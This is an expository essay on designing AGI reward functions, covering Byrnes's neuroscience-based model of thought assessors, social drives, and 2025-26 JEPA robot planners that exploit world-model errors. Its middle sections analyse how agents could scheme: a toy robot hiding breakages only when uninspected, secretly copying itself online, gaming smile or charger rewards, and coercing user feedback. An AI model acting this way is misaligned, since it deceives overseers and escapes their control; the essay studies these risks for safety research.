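Suppose a person downstairs feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater. The critic's first guess for this idea is 0, wearing the sweater produces an override valence of 8, and each override corrects half the error. The guess therefore rises to 4, 6 and then 7 over the first three times the person wears the sweater. During the thirty-second climb up the stairs, the steering subsystem has no evidence about warmth, so it defers. The target then equals the guess, so the error is 0 and the guess doesn't change. Because the guess is positive, the person keeps climbing. The idea of the sweater is active the whole way up, so the critic doesn't have to trace the reward back step by step.

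The critic in this circuit predicts the next override, whereas a textbook critic predicts the sum of future rewards. If a stubbed toe hurts for 20 seconds on Monday and another hurts for 40 seconds on Tuesday, a critic that sums the pain would score Tuesday's accident as twice as bad. Byrnes doesn't remember such accidents that way, and thinks the brain works more like his version. His memory is thin evidence for this, but he also says the choice makes little difference to the overall picture.

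### Rewards that follow a mere thought

This machinery lets a fixed reward function respond to something that no innate circuit can detect. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a big spider, which an innate visual circuit can detect while it is in view. A spider that is still nearby but out of sight is also bad for the person, but no innate circuit can detect that it is there.

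Suppose the reward is −10 for a visible spider and 0 for one that has gone behind the sofa. The critic may at first rate the hidden spider at −6 because the two situations are so similar. But the reward for the hidden spider is always 0, so the estimate moves to −3, then −1.5, and eventually almost to 0. The critic has then learned that closing your eyes is enough to avoid the penalty. Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward. The similarity between the two situations affects only what the critic learns from the reward, and this effect fades with more experience.

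Byrnes proposes instead that the generalization happens upstream of the reward. A thought assessor learns to predict the innate spider signal from the cortex's concepts, so it comes to respond to the thought of a spider behind the sofa as well as to the sight of one. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, which issues a real negative reward of, say, −6. The critic receives this −6 each time the person has the thought, so its estimate needs no correction.

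The assessor could still unlearn the connection. If its target were always the output of the visual detector, a few hidden spiders would train it to predict nothing, and the same problem would appear one step earlier. Defer-to-predictor mode can prevent this. As long as the steering subsystem accepts the prediction, the target matches the assessor's own output, so the assessor doesn't change.

The drawback is that false alarms can also go uncorrected, so the steering subsystem needs a rule for ending them. Byrnes illustrates such a rule with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had Burns stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder, and after about fifteen minutes of terror the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained the assessors.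 He admits that this feels like speculation on top of speculation. A programmer would still have to decide how readily the rule should end alarms. If it ends them too readily, the agent will stop caring about dangers it can't see, and if it almost never ends them, the agent will keep all its false fears.

Byrnes thinks the same mechanism lets people feel sympathy for a friend who is far away. In the delivery robot, a fixed downward-facing sensor could detect the edge of a stairwell, and an assessor trained on that sensor could learn to respond whenever the world model represents stairs behind a closed door. The programmers' rule might subtract ten times the assessor's output from the reward. That rule would never change, but the assessor would keep learning, so part of what determines the reward would be trainable. Byrnes's assessors can therefore learn to use new concepts, which a frozen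 classifier like the one LeCun's design would need for bystanders' pain can't do, but what the assessors respond to may shift as they learn.

### When the critic and the reward function disagree

The critic can also steer an agent away from something the reward function would score highly. For example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Suppose the drug would produce a reward of 10, but the critic, having learned from other experience what addiction does to people, rates the plan of taking it at −6. The reward function can't score the drug's effects while the person is only considering the plan. The person acts on the critic's estimate and never takes the drug, so the reward of 10 never corrects that estimate.

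Most people would call this a good decision, but a designer who expected the agent to follow the reward function would have lost control of it. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralization: the critic matches the reward function in familiar situations but differs from it in new ones. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, where the reward function itself rewards the wrong thing. Ordinarily, the reward function corrects the critic after the agent acts. That is too late if the agent has copied itself onto outside computers or edited its own reward function, as people in effect do when they take naltrexone to block the effects of opioids.

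The steering subsystem can override the critic too. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of intensely salty water. When researchers made the rats salt-deprived for the first time, they were immediately drawn to the lever. Byrnes thinks that the critic still rated the situation as bad but another assessor predicted a taste of salt, and that an innate rule gives that prediction great weight when an animal lacks salt.

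In this model, the relative influence of the critic and the reward function depends on the fixed rules for overriding. Programmers could write a rule that gives a high valence to any plan predicted to bring great pleasure. An agent with that rule would follow its reward function more closely and also be much easier to addict.

### What genes can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022), Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues from the wiring problem that many values and biases can't be hardcoded by genes. Researchers find it hard to scan a trained neural network and locate its concept of a tree. For much the same reason, Turner argues, genes can't locate a person's concept of death, which probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. They therefore can't directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes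 the person afraid.

Byrnes agrees with the premise, and Turner describes his essay as related to Byrnes's earlier writing on the problem. But the premise rules out only a direct connection. Thought assessors provide an indirect one, in which genes supply an innate signal and a learning rule, and learning finds the relevant neurons. This works less well for death than for spiders, because no innate sense detects that a person has died. Pain, suffocation and falling do produce innate signals, and assessors trained on them might learn to respond to thoughts of dying. The resulting fear would depend on what else the person had learned to associate with those signals.

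Byrnes accepts this sort of imprecision. For example, he thinks innate drives lead people to seek social status, but that status itself is too abstract to be an innate goal. Genes could also, in principle, pick out a concept by example. If they stored a few compressed images of trees, a grown brain could find the neurons that respond most strongly to those images and connect them to an innate circuit. Real brains probably don't do this, but the possibility suggests that "inaccessible" is too strong.

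The essay *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to challenge shard theory, the wider account of human values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But heritable differences in values don't refute the premise about wiring, because genes could make one person's innate fear response stronger than another's, and learning could turn that difference into different attitudes to risk.

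A reader also questions Turner's wording in a comment on the essay. The reader estimates that innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions, because people have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion synapses. If an AI were similar, programmers could read its whole reward function and still not know most of what it wanted.

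### Two routes to a safe reward function

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two broad ways to choose the code. In the first, which he calls controlled AGI, the designers decide what the system should pursue and try to produce that motivation directly. The goal might be to invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, or to do whatever the system's supervisor asks.

One way to attempt this is to train a thought assessor on a large collection of videos in which people have labeled the moments that show human flourishing. The AGI would then receive reward according to how strongly its thoughts activated that assessor. Byrnes considers this a lousy method with a better than zero chance of working. Concepts consist of many associations that usually go together, but in unusual cases only some of them apply. For instance, if somebody believes in a false god, it is unclear whether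 talking them out of it counts as helping them. An AGI that invents new technologies would meet many such cases, and Byrnes has no good method for making it extend its concepts in ways people would endorse.

Developers may prefer a reward that is easier to measure, such as a bank account balance. Byrnes expects this to work well until the AI becomes competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank. He thinks controlling an AGI may be impossible, since there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature.

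The other route is social-instinct AGI. Researchers would work out which innate circuits lead people to feel compassion and guilt, leave out or weaken drives such as the lust for power, and build the rest into the AGI. The designers wouldn't know the AGI's particular goals in advance, but they would understand the process that produced them. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about this route because human kindness is a precedent for it.

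Neuroscientists would first have to find the circuits. Byrnes thinks they can realistically hope to understand something like the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. Removing the unpleasant drives could also have side effects. He believes that compassion and the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes depend on separate circuits, but other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

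Even a good copy would differ from a person. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. Designers therefore couldn't predict its behaviour from human behaviour alone. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which Byrnes says would fill a textbook that nobody has written.

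A loving upbringing can't replace the instincts. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in human families, and some attempts ended in terrible injuries. The effects of an upbringing may also fade. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, much as grown children pick up new habits when they move away, and Byrnes expects its innate drives and the real world to matter more in the long run than its childhood. He makes an exception for irreversible actions, because an AGI might take one before later experience could change its mind.

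Byrnes recommends working on both routes, partly because they can be combined. For example, an AGI with an assigned task could also have some social instincts to protect against wildly unexpected behaviour. Under either route, commercial pressure might lead companies to gradually loosen the controls because they slow the system down, or to replace generous instincts with selfish ones because selfish systems compete better.

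### Evidence, conjecture and working code

The evidence is strongest for innate circuits that control complex behaviour. In his announcement of the new version, Byrnes points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. He expects the same to be true of humans.

The claim that the cortex and its neighbours learn from scratch is more controversial. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, supports it for the cortex. A reader of the series objected that newborn opossums, after a gestation of only 11 to 13 days, climb into their mother's pouch and latch onto a teat, which seems too complicated for a reflex. Byrnes replied by citing a 1982 study in which infant rats appeared to suckle normally after their cortex was removed. This is evidence that suckling doesn't require a cortex, but the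 operation left other parts of the proposed learning subsystem in place.

Neuroscientists widely agree that the cerebellum is involved in supervised learning. Byrnes further proposes that it contains about 300,000 short-term predictors, which send signals slightly early to make up for delays in the nervous system. He got this number by dividing an estimated 15 million Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, by 50 cells per predictor, a figure from mice. He hasn't run simulations of the theory. An error here would have little effect on the rest of his account, since people can live independently without a cerebellum.

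The loop between the thought assessors and the steering subsystem matters much more, and it is largely conjecture. Byrnes gives five reasons to believe in it: it would be useful to an animal, it fits introspection, it could have evolved gradually, and it is compatible with both brain anatomy and experiments on conditioning. Only the last two rest on laboratory data, and compatibility with known results is weaker support than a successful new prediction. He presents the model as his own belief rather than a consensus, and says that nobody has yet written a careful review of his neuroscience claims. If those claims are wrong, he thinks readers should throw out the rest of the series.

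Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes describes its algorithm as a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that has yet to be invented. Some ingredients exist separately, including agents that combine a world model with a critic, rewards for curiosity, and classifiers that could direct an agent's attention to human speech. Byrnes thinks an AGI could probably do without its curiosity drive once it had learned that information is useful. He presents the assessor loop through diagrams and toy models, and one small group has set out to simulate instinct-guided learning in a toy world. The social instincts are further from working code, because researchers would first have to work out what the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compute.

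## Can human values be written as a fixed reward function?

Byrnes thinks the missing code for human social instincts is short. He guesses that the brain's whole reward function would take hundreds or low thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), but he says nobody knows what those lines are. People who say that nobody can program human values may be making any of three different claims.

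One objection is that human values are too complex to write down. This is plausible for an adult's opinions about every possible dilemma, but programmers wouldn't have to write those if a short list of drives and a lifetime of learning could produce them, as Byrnes thinks happens in people. Another objection is that programmers could write the list but don't yet know what belongs on it, in which case they might learn this from neuroscience. They might also be able to write it only by referring to concepts the agent has learned, since no sensor detects that a friend is disappointed. The meaning of some of the code would then depend on the trainable part of the agent.

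### Sympathy reward

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) sketches a circuit of small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem that could produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes knows of no experiment that has found the cells that would mark somebody as a friend or an enemy. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the circuit's output into four rewards. Here Alice is reacting to Bob's feelings:

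| | Bob's mind is on something else | Bob is thinking about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sees Bob as a friend | Sympathy reward: she enjoys his pleasure and dislikes his suffering | Approval reward: she enjoys his good opinion and dislikes his bad one |
| Alice sees Bob as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she enjoys his suffering | Provocation reward: she enjoys picking a fight with him |

All four are stronger when Bob seems important to Alice. Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AI by fixing the setting at "friend", but he worries that an agent without spite might be worse at simulating people who feel it.

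Innate detectors for faces and voices help trigger sympathy reward, and thought assessors extend it to friends who are far away. This reward is meant to make Alice help Bob when he is in pain, but she can also end the unpleasant feeling by looking away. Suppose the delivery robot receives −1 for every second it believes somebody is in distress. Helping a fallen visitor takes 20 seconds, for a total of −20. If the robot instead turns into another corridor and thinks about its parcels, the penalty stops after 2 seconds, so it scores higher by leaving even though the rule is working as written.

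People can also escape the feeling by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or doing fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety, love and the pleasure of imagining how compassionate one looks all contribute. A programmer who copied only sympathy reward would leave these out.

Sympathy can also go to things that don't need it. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, the chatbot that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help. Even when sympathy goes to the right person, it can favour bad kinds of help. For example, it gives Alice some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually outweighs that motive.

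### Approval reward

According to *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Alice gets approval reward when a friend or somebody she admires has good or bad feelings while thinking about her, and a weaker form of it when she only imagines this. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people sought imagined approval 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride.

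This drive makes people want to help their friends, follow the norms their friends admire, and criticize anyone who breaks them. But those norms depend on whom a person admires. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. The same reward function could therefore produce honesty in one group and ruthlessness in another. The drive can also lead people to lie, flatter and compete for credit. Flattery is encouraged both by powerful people, who enjoy the company of flatterers, and by their subordinates, who want approval from someone important.

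Byrnes thinks approval reward restrains people a little even when they are sure nobody will find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can make people anxious even when they know the spider can't escape. A reader objected that private guilt feels like a penalty for breaking the rule, with no imagined audience. Byrnes answered that people can believe they are safe from discovery and still react as if they might be caught. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. Byrnes says he could easily explain either result of most psychology experiments that readers propose.

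### Putting both drives into a machine

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers what sympathy reward and approval reward would do in an AI far more capable than people. With sympathy reward alone, the AI might maximize pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that approval reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes.

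The balance between the sympathy reward and the AI's other motives matters, and nobody knows how to set it. Byrnes reasons that an extremely strong sympathy reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between must have an effect without taking over. This doesn't show that any such balance is safe. A balance that works for an AI that only gives advice might also be wrong for one that can reorganize society.

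Another worry is that approval reward works only among people of similar power. An AI that wanted admiration and faced no resistance could brainwash everyone into adoring it. Byrnes replies that pride doesn't always need a real audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. He concludes that this kind of pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if designers set it up correctly.

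An AI that only wanted its supervisor's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the supervisor reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes would rather start with a non-social drive. Someone who loves wine, for example, comes to admire other wine lovers and then takes pride in being one. An AI with an innate dislike of confusion might similarly come to take pride in honesty and clear explanations. Byrnes bases this partly on introspection about his own temperament, which is weak evidence about a machine, and he says some of the mechanism is still unclear to him.

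To put any of this into code, programmers would have to connect the reward function to the AI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes considers giving the AI emotions of its own that it could use to recognize other people's. He currently leans towards having the AI watch a lot of video, then having programmers search its world model for emotion concepts and label them. He doubts that anyone could write these concepts by hand, because the AI has to learn the hard part, which is how sadness relates to faces, voices and situations. His proposal therefore supports the claim that programmers can write values only by referring to concepts the AI has learned.

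A reader of one of Byrnes's 2025 essays argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than innate drives. The reader's example was that most people before the 18th century did not object to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. He also accepts that a good reward function would need a suitable training environment. So even if the reward function's code is short, people may have to choose what the AI experiences.

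### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Sympathy and approval reward both depend on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include a video game score and the reward model used to train a chatbot, which receives only the chatbot's text. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

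A penalty for lying applies only when the lie is detected. Suppose a robot breaks 100 parcels in a year and an inspector checks 90 of them. Reporting a breakage has a reward of −10. Hiding one has a reward of −30 if the inspector finds it and 0 otherwise.

| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reports every breakage | −1,000 |
| Hides every breakage | −2,700 |
| Hides only the 10 that nobody checks | −900 |

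Raising the penalty for hiding doesn't change the last row, because the robot never incurs it. Byrnes expects capable agents to go much further. For example, an agent could secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and computing power, because a powerful ally would help it score well on almost any reward function.

Developers could stage fake opportunities to misbehave and punish the agent for taking them, hoping that it would learn to dislike misbehaviour. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have repeatedly caught escaping. The prisoner still wants to escape and would if the guards were gone. This comparison is less convincing for an agent whose desires are still forming, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment.

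Training might also favour "be honest" because it is simpler than "be honest unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that game-playing agents can already learn exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He also thinks an agent would first learn to avoid getting caught, because that is more closely connected to how people react.

Perhaps the best objection comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who favours reward functions that get smarter along with the agent. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop an agent from sliding gradually from flattery into manipulation. But they would miss some cases, so he thinks the agent would still learn to avoid getting caught. In the parcel example, though, the robot benefits from a missed check only if it can predict the miss. If the checks are unpredictable, hiding a breakage has an average reward of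 −27, and the robot does better to report it. Byrnes would call this deterrence, because the robot would still hide a breakage if it were sure of getting away with it. He expects very powerful AIs to tell real opportunities to do so from fake ones.

Another objection is that developers already train chatbots on behaviour-only rewards without producing agents that plot coups. Byrnes says this training is too weak to show the problem, because most of a chatbot's abilities come from predicting text and developers limit how much the reward can change the model. He points out that models with more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated. At the time of writing, he thought these models probably weren't yet scheming in the way he predicts.

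Developers could also reward only short-term results, so that a long-term scheme would bring no benefit. Byrnes rejects this mainly because he thinks it would make the agent too limited. He also doesn't claim that rewarding thoughts is enough for safety. He thinks curiosity, which depends on what the agent knows, makes the problem worse.

### Fitting desires closely or loosely

Programmers will probably make mistakes in a reward function, whether it scores thoughts or behaviour. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a dilemma about how much an agent should learn from a flawed reward function. As the critic learns, the agent's desires match the function more closely, including its errors.

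Suppose the robot earns 1 point whenever a recipient smiles. At first it learns to value careful deliveries, which earn a smile 60% of the time. Later it discovers that playing a funny video earns a smile 90% of the time, even when the parcel is broken. If the critic keeps learning, the robot will prefer the video.

Engineers could stop the critic's updates before the robot discovers this. The robot would then still value careful deliveries, but it might not know how to apply that value in new circumstances. If the building replaced handovers with lockers, for example, the frozen critic might favour a neatly filled locker, a search for the recipient, or neither. If the robot found the video before the updates stopped, it would keep a desire nobody wanted.

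Designers could instead stop only some updates, as the brain does in Byrnes's account of the hidden spider. He thinks the brain's learned detector of other people likewise updates only when someone is physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion for absent friends.

He illustrates this with a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad. In 2025 he attributed much of this to the paused updates, but in the 2026 notes he says he overstated the connection. It matters more that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. Pausing updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion.

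Alternatively, programmers could find the concept of human flourishing in the world model and give it a permanently high value. Byrnes described such a plan in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it. People judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to work well even in unfamiliar cases. An AI without those reactions could rely only on the associations it had learned.

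Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but if he has to choose, he mostly favours continued updating, which is how people already live. He would also like to postpone the hardest cases by building an AI that works out how to handle the risks of superintelligence and discusses its conclusions with people, without acting on them. He expects this plan to fail, but prefers it to the alternatives he can think of.

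### Objectives built from measurements and feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton instead propose building an agent's objective from measurements of the world and adjusting it with feedback from the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the objective could combine heart rate, sleep and step count. A trained network would turn these measurements into a reward. If the user complained of exhaustion, further training could make the reward depend more on sleep and less on steps.

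Programmers then don't have to specify everything in advance, but they give up a fixed reward rule and keep only the aim of satisfying the user constant. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replies that an agent could get better feedback by forcing people to give it. If the objective included signs of happiness and distress, the agent could alter people so that they showed more happiness. He challenges readers to write down any reward function for human well-being, and says he will explain how an agent could exploit it.

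User feedback can correct a fitness coach that recommends too much walking, because the user notices the problem and can complain, but it can't correct an agent that prevents the user from complaining. Byrnes's examples are thought experiments about much more capable agents, so they don't show that the method would fail in a fitness app.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that this kind of literal-mindedness will return as a serious problem, though today's language models can make the worry seem outdated. His reason is that programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language.

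### What an incomplete or simple reward can't do

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied objectives that leave out something people care about. Suppose a robot divides 10 units of effort between speed and quiet. People's satisfaction is ln(speed) + ln(quiet), where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra unit of either adds more when there is little of it. The robot's objective contains only ln(speed).

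| Speed | Quiet | Robot's score | People's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

At first, the robot's score and people's satisfaction rise together. After the halfway point, the robot gives up the remaining quiet for a little more speed, and satisfaction falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived the conditions under which this happens for any incomplete objective in their model. They found that outcomes can improve if the objective accounts for the whole state or if people can update it over time. This is a reason not to fix an objective permanently while it is incomplete.

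Sympathy reward could help with harms that programmers forgot to include, such as noise, because they can still make people unhappy. But it would miss things people value apart from their feelings, such as running their own lives.

Designers can also put too much into a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a designer who knows a delivery robot needs a charged battery might add 1 point for every step it spends at the charger. If a delivery takes 20 steps and earns 10 points, the robot can earn 20 points in the same time by staying plugged in.

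A different limit applies even when designers know exactly what they want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that no reward defined on single states and actions can express certain tasks. Suppose people want a robot to keep left everywhere or keep right everywhere, and don't mind which. The robot alternates between two corridors, whichever side it uses. For "always left" to score better than "left in the first corridor, right in the second", left must earn more than right in the second corridor. For "always right" to score better than "right in the first, left in the second", right must earn more than left there, so no such reward can satisfy both conditions.

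The problem disappears if the state includes which side the robot used last, because the designer can then penalize switching. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient procedures for finding a suitable reward, or showing that none exists, in the kinds of task they studied. Their result therefore shows that the choice of state limits what a reward can express, not that human values are impossible to write as a reward function.

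In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes also argues that an agent that cares only whether people end up in control could take over now and give control back later. He suggests also scoring each whole plan by how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". That score would count against a temporary takeover, as long as the agent's learned concept of control matched what people meant by it.

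## Robot planners that score predicted states against a goal image

The working robots closest to LeCun's 2022 design have a much simpler objective than a list of drives. A person gives the robot a photograph of the finished task, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result resembles the photograph. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot arm. LeCun was part of the team that built it at Meta.

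### Learning from video, then from a robot arm

The researchers first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with no information about actions. They hid patches of each video and trained the encoder, together with a temporary predictor, to fill in the latent representation of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder so that later training couldn't change how it represents a scene.

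A robot can't learn what its own movements will do from video alone, so the researchers trained a world model on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the training used no rewards or task labels. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter of a second. The world model learned to predict the latent state of the next video frame. It was also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output, because small errors build up when a planner chains predictions together.

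To plan, the system encodes the current camera image as z and the goal image as z_goal. For a candidate sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T, the world model P predicts the latent state after the last action, and the cost is

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's present position, and the bars mean that the program subtracts the two latent states number by number, ignores the signs and adds up the differences. Suppose a latent state had only three numbers and the goal was (3, 0, 5). A plan that the model predicts will end at (3, 1, 5) would score 1, which is better than the score of 3 for a plan predicted to end at (1, 0, 4). The real latent state has about 360,000 numbers per image.

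The planner searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted states best match the goal image, draws new ones near those, and repeats. In one set of tests it drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, looked only one action ahead, and took 16 seconds to choose each action. The robot carried out that action and planned again.

### What the arms could do

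Assran and colleagues tested the system without further training in two labs that didn't appear in the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy already trained on over a million robot recordings, which they fine-tuned on the same collection of Franka recordings. Each figure is the average across the two labs, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
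| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are good for so little robot data, although a single trial changes a figure by 5 points. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program switched to the second picture after 4 steps and to the third after another 10. People and a fixed schedule therefore did the job that LeCun gives to the configurator. The researchers also had to try camera positions by hand until one worked.

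### A picture in place of the intrinsic cost

V-JEPA 2-AC has only the task objective from LeCun's design. Its objective function has no guardrail and no terms for battery charge, excessive force or anyone's pain.

The distance rule is untrained, and the frozen encoder always gives the same image the same latent state. But whoever takes the goal photograph determines everything specific about the goal. People can therefore change the task without retraining anything, which is one of the advantages LeCun wanted, but the design doesn't provide an objective that persists across tasks.

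The formula also scores only the last predicted state. If the arm swings past somebody's face and ends in the right place, the swing adds no penalty. Damage that is visible at the end does add one, because the scene no longer matches the photograph, but nobody has chosen its size. Suppose knocking over a glass changes the latent state by 0.5, and putting the cup down slightly off target changes it by 1. The planner will then knock over the glass if that lets it place the cup exactly. The relative penalties depend on how the encoder learned to represent glasses and cups from internet video.

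Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger movements were out of distribution for the model. The cap is the closest thing to a safety limit. It probably makes the arm safer, but it would still allow a short movement into someone's hand.

### Successors in 2026

Meta's next system, described in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), uses world models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. It still scores a plan by the distance between the last predicted state and one goal image. LeCun had left Meta in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), so RoboJEPA isn't a guide to what AMI Labs is building.

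With a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but this time the robot was given only the final image. π0.5, a policy that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials and 0% of lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" were too rare in π0.5's training data. A goal image avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

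The researchers also tested whether a simulated arm could reach a position behind a kitchen appliance. The models managed this only with around ten times the training compute that simple reaching needed, and only after training to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. With smaller models, the arm got stuck on the wrong side. The planner's objective has no term for hitting the appliance, so the planner goes around it only because a blocked arm doesn't match the goal image. If the obstacle were a vase that the arm could push aside, the planner would have little reason to avoid it, apart from any difference the vase made to the final image.

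Other successors change how they measure the distance. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distance at every predicted step, which favours plans that get close to the goal early. *GeoWorld* (2026) uses a curved geometry and gains about 3 percentage points over V-JEPA 2 on three-step planning tasks. According to the summary in *VJEPA* (2026), *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) proposes training the latent space so that distances approximate a value function. The distance then serves partly as a critic, which may make planning easier but also makes more of the objective depend on learning.

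None of these systems adds a drive, a term for people's welfare or a guardrail. Some planners from 2026 add a second term to the cost function, but it penalizes plans whose outcomes the world model has probably mispredicted.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A world model can be accurate on nearly every plan and still mislead a planner. Suppose a robot has 1,000 quick routes to its goal, all of which would knock over a glass, and some slower routes that wouldn't. The world model correctly predicts the accident on 990 of the quick routes but wrongly predicts that the glass will stay upright on the other 10. For a quick route picked at random, the model would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a planner that searches for the fastest route predicted to leave the glass upright will pick one of those 10. A guardrail against broken glasses wouldn't prevent the accident, because it would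 score the same wrong predictions.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this effect in simulators. LeCun was among the researchers. They carried out each plan and calculated

gap = actual distance to the goal − predicted distance to the goal

The gap is the robot's actual final distance from the goal minus the distance the model predicted, so a predicted distance of 1 and an actual distance of 9 give a gap of 8. The first test used gradient-based planning, the kind LeCun described in 2022. In a maze task, the predicted distance fell as the search continued but the actual distance didn't, so the gap grew. Planning with the cross-entropy method (CEM) showed practically no gap.

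One remedy was to run the planner's own plans in the simulator and train the world model on what happened. This should have corrected the model exactly where the planner was exploiting it. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but stayed at 76% for pushing a block and 80% for getting past a wall.

Adversarial training worked better. For each recorded step, the researchers calculated the small change to the action and latent state that would most increase the model's prediction error, then trained the model on the altered example. Success rose to 98% in the maze, 92% with the block and 96% with the wall, which matched or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. They think this training made the planning objective change more smoothly as the actions changed, leaving fewer false low points where the search could get stuck.

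### Longer searches with worse results

CEM's apparent immunity didn't hold up in later tests. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out CEM's plan after every round of the search instead of only at the end. On 148 problems in which an agent has to get through a door in a wall, they found:

| Rounds of search | Plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
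| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling as the search continued, but after 30 rounds the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This figure ranged from 14% to 68% in seven combinations of world model, task and planner, and was at most 8% in the others.

Tian and colleagues traced the wall failures to a mistake in the released training data. The agent moved two units in the video for each unit of action, but its stored position changed by only one. The model learned both rates, and CEM exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. Training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed the mistake.

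The predicted outcomes don't reveal these bad plans either, because the planner chose them for looking successful. Their scores separated failing plans from working ones about as well as random guessing. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped with the wall but didn't change the failure rate in a cube task, where the planner found misleading combinations of ordinary actions.

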